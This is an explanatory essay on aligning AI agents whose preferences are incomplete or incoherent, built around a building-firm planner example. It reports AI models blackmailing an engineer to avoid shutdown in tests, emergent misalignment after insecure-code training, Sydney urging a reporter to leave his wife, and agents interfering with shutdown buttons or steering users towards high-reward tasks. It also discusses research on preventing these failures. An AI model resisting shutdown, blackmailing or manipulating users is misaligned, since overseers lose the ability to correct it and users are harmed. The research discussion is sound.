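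Meeting both conditions is not enough to keep the building firm's owner and planner aligned. If an hour of work costs $30, the planner's rate implies spending up to $3 million to prevent a death, and the owner's implies up to $30 million. Both parties are coherent, and a society could tolerate either figure, but the planner's decision about the 30 hours is still an unwelcome surprise to the owner. The owner needed to know what the planner's rate was, not just that the planner had one.

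Prediction is also possible without coherence. Anyone who knows that an agent values an hour at $8 in a store and $30 at work can predict its choices in both places. Ajayi and colleagues' own results show something similar in language models. Fewer than 60% of the models' seven-step curves rose without a dip, but a simple statistical model could still predict many of the underlying choices. The researchers fitted it to 80% of the comparisons on each ladder and tested it on the rest. Given one trial in which the language model chose the ladder's statement and one in which it didn't, the statistical model gave the first a higher probability about 92% of the time, compared with 66% when the researchers shuffled the steps. Even for a version of GLM-4.5 that passed the strict test on only 10% of its curves, knowing the step significantly improved prediction on 99% of ladders.

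These predictions were about held-out comparisons that used the same ladders and the same 30 statements as the rest. Coherence is more valuable when an agent faces unfamiliar kinds of choices. Suppose an agent trades off goods from 30 domains, one of which is money, at constant rates. If it is globally coherent, the 29 rates between money and the other goods are enough to work out all the others. If it isn't, each of the 435 pairs of domains may need its own test, and the results may change with the setting.

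The argument shows that coherence makes trust easier and lets it extend further, but not that trust requires coherence. People trust a dentist with their teeth without knowing how she would weigh money against friendship, because her job doesn't require that comparison and professional rules cover many of the comparisons it does require.

### Agreement through roles

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with standards for particular roles, much as people have different obligations as parents and as workers. In narrow decisions such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people are usually willing to weigh quality against cost or time against comfort, so a utility function can serve as the standard. But designers go wrong when they assume that the same function applies elsewhere. When people rate a chatbot's answers during training, for example, they judge how well each answer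 follows the instructions, not how good it would be for the user's life as a whole.

A general-purpose assistant works across many contexts, so it needs a standard for comparisons between them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume that a preference from one context holds in another, and it recognizes that some options are hard to compare. When they are, it helps the person make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is best. In the building firm, a planner that followed this ideal would ask the owner to decide on the 30-hour trade. It would only need to know that nobody had yet approved a trade like this one, not what the owner's rate was.

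A planner that asks its owner about every new tradeoff is safe, but it takes up the owner's time and may save little work. One that handles thousands of tradeoffs a day can't ask about them all. The owner could instead set a rule, such as never adding a unit of risk to save less than 100 hours. That rule fixes an exchange rate between risk and time for one role, but it doesn't determine how the owner values safety elsewhere.

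When a system affects many people, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want those people to negotiate its standards. They expect agreeing on a limited set of rules to be much easier than agreeing on a ranking of all possible outcomes. When talks fail, a system could follow the rules the parties would have agreed on, or each party could run its own system if doing so hardly affects anyone else. Neither remedy works well when a system imposes large costs on outsiders and the parties dispute what a fair bargain would be. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that disagreement is more dangerous in such cases, and hope that people will at least negotiate minimal safety standards.

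### Society as a patchwork

*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to whole societies, using the philosopher Richard Rorty's image of a quilt. The patches are communities with their own norms, and the stitching is courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. Members of opposing parties can pass laws together without sharing values, as long as they follow the rules of the legislature. Someone who loses a court case may accept the ruling because the procedure was valid, because the state will enforce it, or because they benefit from the system in other ways.

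On this view, an AI system should learn what is appropriate in each setting. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from a program that helps comedians but unacceptable from one that provides technical support, even if the same model runs both. Leibo and colleagues would tell systems more about their setting, let communities shape the norms of the systems they use, update those norms continually through feedback, and divide authority among users, developers, platforms and regulators. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) likewise describes a stable society as a group with ways to resolve conflicts, and expresses doubt that alignment is a useful idea for governing AI.

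But agreement within each patch can't settle disputes between patches. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. The baker's community and the couple's may each have clear norms, but someone has to decide which norm applies in the shop. A court can decide that case without ranking religious freedom against equal treatment in general. The decision then guides similar cases, so a society can build up cross-domain comparisons case by case.

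This depends on the losing side being unable to ignore the court. Leibo and colleagues recognize that one party, human or AI, could become powerful enough to ignore it. They recommend spreading power across many institutions and designing feedback that grows stronger when someone tries to manipulate it, but they don't explain how to build such institutions. They argue more convincingly that disagreement persists despite education and discussion than that existing institutions could restrain a very capable AI system.

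### What fills the gaps in an agreement

Even two parties who want to cooperate can't write down every trade in advance. Economists call an agreement that specifies the reward for every action in every circumstance a complete contingent contract. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why real contracts are incomplete. People can't foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and courts can't verify some facts. Sometimes the parties leave a term open on purpose because they will know more later. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but neither side means it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop.

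Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the reward functions used to train AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons. In their main example, a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. It learned the task in an empty room, so when a vase appears in its path, it knocks the vase over. A human mover paid per box would walk around it. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she knows she could lose money, her job or her reputation if she broke one, and she would probably feel ashamed. Lawyers would call the duty to avoid the vase an implied term.

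The mover has to predict how her community would judge breaking the vase, and a fixed rule against breaking things can't replace that knowledge. If the boxes hold equipment that injured people urgently need, most communities would want her to sacrifice the vase. If the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods, they may want her to take the longer route. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need AI systems that can make such predictions and weigh the expected disapproval against an action.

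Outside norms can therefore supply exchange rates that the parties lack. If a building code forbids the riskier method, that settles the 30-hour case, whatever rate the owner or the planner would have used. If the code allows it, custom in the trade may settle the case instead. Both parties need to consult the same norms and accept the result, but neither needs to become globally coherent.

When no outside norm applies, the parties can renegotiate. Suppose the agreement lets the planner's supplier, which shares the planner's values, decide on the 30-hour trade. The supplier would gain the equivalent of 20 hours from it, and the owner would lose 70, so both are better off if the owner pays the supplier something worth between 20 and 70 hours to drop the trade. If the agreement gives the owner a veto instead, the supplier would pay at most 20 hours' worth for permission and the owner would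 want at least 70, so the trade doesn't happen. The trade is dropped in both cases, but the original agreement determines whether the owner has to pay to stop it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect the same to hold for an advanced AI system that resists changes to its goals. Its original reward would affect how much it takes to buy the system out, which is a reason to plan for later changes from the start.

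This kind of repair is harder when a party has preference gaps. If the owner can't say how many hours or dollars would make up for a unit of risk, there may be no compensation that is clearly acceptable. The two parties can still agree on a procedure, such as letting a safety inspector decide.

Rewards can also create a disagreement that nobody intended. Economists have shown that paying people for what is easy to measure draws effort away from what isn't, which is why a fixed salary can be better for teachers than a bonus based on test scores. In the building firm, hours are easy to record, but a small change in the chance of a fatal accident is hard to detect. A designer who rewards the planner mainly for saving hours may teach it to give little weight to risk, even if it still ranks safe jobs above dangerous ones when they take equally long.

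### When one party makes its values more systematic

A working agreement can break down because one party tries to think more clearly. Suppose the planner has adopted the owner's rule and refuses a unit of risk, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a worker's death, for anything less than 100 hours. It then starts to see safety and speed as two ways to give people more time, a kind of shift Ngo calls value systematization. A worker with 40 years left to live would lose about 350,000 hours by dying, so a unit of risk takes away 35 hours on average. The planner now accepts a unit of risk to save 50 hours of work, a trade both parties would have refused a week earlier.

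The planner is now more coherent. It still prefers less risk and shorter jobs, so it would pass every test within either domain. Its new rate also has a rationale, which the rule of 100 hours may have lacked. But the owner never agreed that an hour of work and an hour of life are worth the same, and may think imposing a risk of death on a worker is wrong for other reasons.

The owner could also break the agreement by becoming more systematic while the planner kept to the old rule. Staying in agreement therefore depends on the parties changing together, or at least telling each other before they act on a change. If the planner must submit new exchange rates for approval, it can reason freely without surprising anyone.

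### When one party disagrees with itself

The owner's preferences may also conflict with one another. In *The self-unalignment problem*, Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar (2023) point out that alignment is a relation between two systems, so its meaning depends on both. They model a person or group as a set of parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and a procedure that turns those goals into action. "What the owner wants" could then mean whatever the procedure produces, what the separate parts want, or what a better procedure would produce.

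An AI assistant can go wrong whether it serves only a person's stated request or tries to serve all their underlying wishes. Suppose someone asks an assistant to make them more productive at work. If it serves only that request, it might make them stop caring about friends, family and art, since these compete with work for attention. It would then be ignoring other parts of the person. Now suppose the person asks for help choosing a holiday with their partner, and the assistant tries to serve all their underlying wishes. It might conclude that they secretly want to separate, and book somewhere horrible to bring on an argument. This would override the way the person has chosen to balance those wishes.

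A bargain among the parts may not stay fair. Kulveit and Hadshar cite a theorem by the AI researcher Andrew Critch about a machine that serves two parties with different beliefs. If the machine follows a policy that neither party could improve on without harming the other, it must over time give priority to the party whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. Kulveit and Hadshar call this result somewhat cruel. Suppose the firm's finance manager and safety officer start with equal weight. Ten times in a row, the manager gives a probability of 60% to what happens, while the officer gives 50%. The manager's weight grows by a factor of 1.2 relative to the officer's each time and ends at about 86% of the total. The officer has lost most of her influence because of her forecasts, although safety matters as much as before.

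Kulveit and Hadshar's most provocative example is Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that told a *New York Times* reporter in 2023 that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Most people took this as plain misalignment, but the reporter also wanted a striking story and got one. Microsoft seems to have instructed the chatbot to be engaging as well as inoffensive, and parts of the company may have welcomed the attention. Kulveit and Hadshar argue that if nobody specifies how a system should handle a divided person or company, almost any behaviour can count as alignment with some part of that person or company. They don't claim that Sydney was well aligned.

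One commenter replied that people needn't worry if someone's conflicting preferences can be resolved in several ways, because many of the results would be good and people only need a process they trust. Kulveit answered that he was less worried about having several possible results than about starting a process that nobody understands. He would expect reasonable conclusions from people who deliberated for thousands of years, but not from a series of language models that decided how to train their successors. The commenter's point still suggests that the owner needn't resolve every conflict between finance and safety before using the planner, but should decide who settles those conflicts and stop the planner from taking over that job.

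### Whether training carries from one domain to another

Developers can't train an AI system in every situation it will meet, so they need good behaviour to carry over to new situations. A locally coherent system may learn to behave well in one setting without changing elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such a failure in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. Nearly all the models' training in harmless behaviour consisted of conversations, but people were starting to use them as agents that send emails and operate software. When tested as agents in fictional scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

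The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests, in which an assistant declined to misbehave. This lowered the average rate of misconduct on three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Using nearly three times as much of this material lowered it to about 1%.

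A dataset about one twenty-eighth the size of the largest one produced a similar result. In its conversations, the assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, but never has to act on a dilemma of its own. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour than the models trained on imitations of the test. Training on such imitations brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the test.

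Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it taught reasons as well as correct actions. The quality of the answers clearly mattered too. To make the dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%, so advice on dilemmas doesn't carry over just because it concerns ethics.

Bad conduct can spread as well. Jan Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions it did so about 20% of the time, while the original model hardly ever did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure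 code for a security class, although the code was the same.

In both studies, the apparent reason for an action affected how far the effects of training spread. A model may learn little about its general character from declining one kind of bait, but more from explaining why blackmail is wrong or from deceiving a user who trusts it. The evidence for this explanation comes from only a few models and kinds of training, and developers can't yet count on the effect. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that training directly on situations like those in a test can make misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer elsewhere.

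A planner's good record in scheduling therefore gives the building firm's owner weak evidence about how it will handle purchasing or hiring. If the effects of training spread widely across domains, the owner would have fewer domains to check, but each training mistake would also be more serious, because the flaw could spread just as widely.

### Leaving some gaps open on purpose

Preference gaps make an agent harder to match, but they could also make it safer. An agent that ranks all outcomes on one scale will usually care whether someone shuts it down, because the timing affects how much it can achieve. Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences between outcomes with the same shutdown time but preference gaps between outcomes with different shutdown times.

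Suppose the owner is equally likely to shut the planner down this Friday, when it will have finished 4 jobs, or the following Friday, when it will have finished 9. The planner could give up one job to interfere with the shutdown button, which would raise the chance of the later date to 90%. A planner that maximizes the expected number of jobs would interfere, because its average would rise from 6.5 to 7.5 (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 8). Thornley's agent compares the plans separately for each date. If it interferes, it finishes 3 jobs instead of 4 by the first Friday, or 8 instead of 9 by the second. If it rejects plans that are worse for every shutdown date, it will leave the button alone. For the same reason, it won't give up any jobs to bring a shutdown forward.

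Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extend the idea to assistants that move between tasks. A designer might give an assistant a separate reward function for each task and have it maximize the total. Even if each function is harmless on its own, the assistant would have a reason to steer its user towards tasks that earn more reward. If easy requests earn 10 points and hard ones earn 4, the assistant gains by persuading the user to make easy requests. To prevent this, they would have the assistant rank outcomes only when those outcomes involve the same tasks at the same times. The assistant would try to do each task well without preferring one sequence of tasks to another.

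Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to build such gaps into large systems. Thornley and colleagues have described a reinforcement learning method for the shutdown case, but it may not work for changes of task. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also don't claim that gaps are the only solution. A simple tool that stops when it finishes a calculation has no reason to resist shutdown, and a globally coherent agent might accept correction if it is uncertain what its user wants.

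The gaps might also close. Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent's subsystems could gain by making contracts that turn gaps into preferences. A planner might adopt a broader value, such as finishing as many jobs as possible, which ranks 9 jobs above 4 whatever the date. Training could have the same effect if it gave longer runs higher scores simply because they finished more work. Petersen proves that agents with gaps can avoid sure losses, so the planner wouldn't have to close its gaps to escape exploitation, but training or reflection could still close them. Developers would have to keep checking, for example by testing whether a slightly larger reward makes the agent start giving something up to delay its shutdown.

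Even a lasting gap in an agent's preferences offers limited protection. An agent that won't give anything up to disable its shutdown button also won't give anything up to repair it if someone else breaks it, unless its designers give it a separate reason to. And a planner with a gap between risk and hours might accept or refuse the 30-hour trade, since it prefers neither option. To protect the owner, it also needs a rule for what to do when it has no preference, such as keeping to the safer plan until the owner decides.
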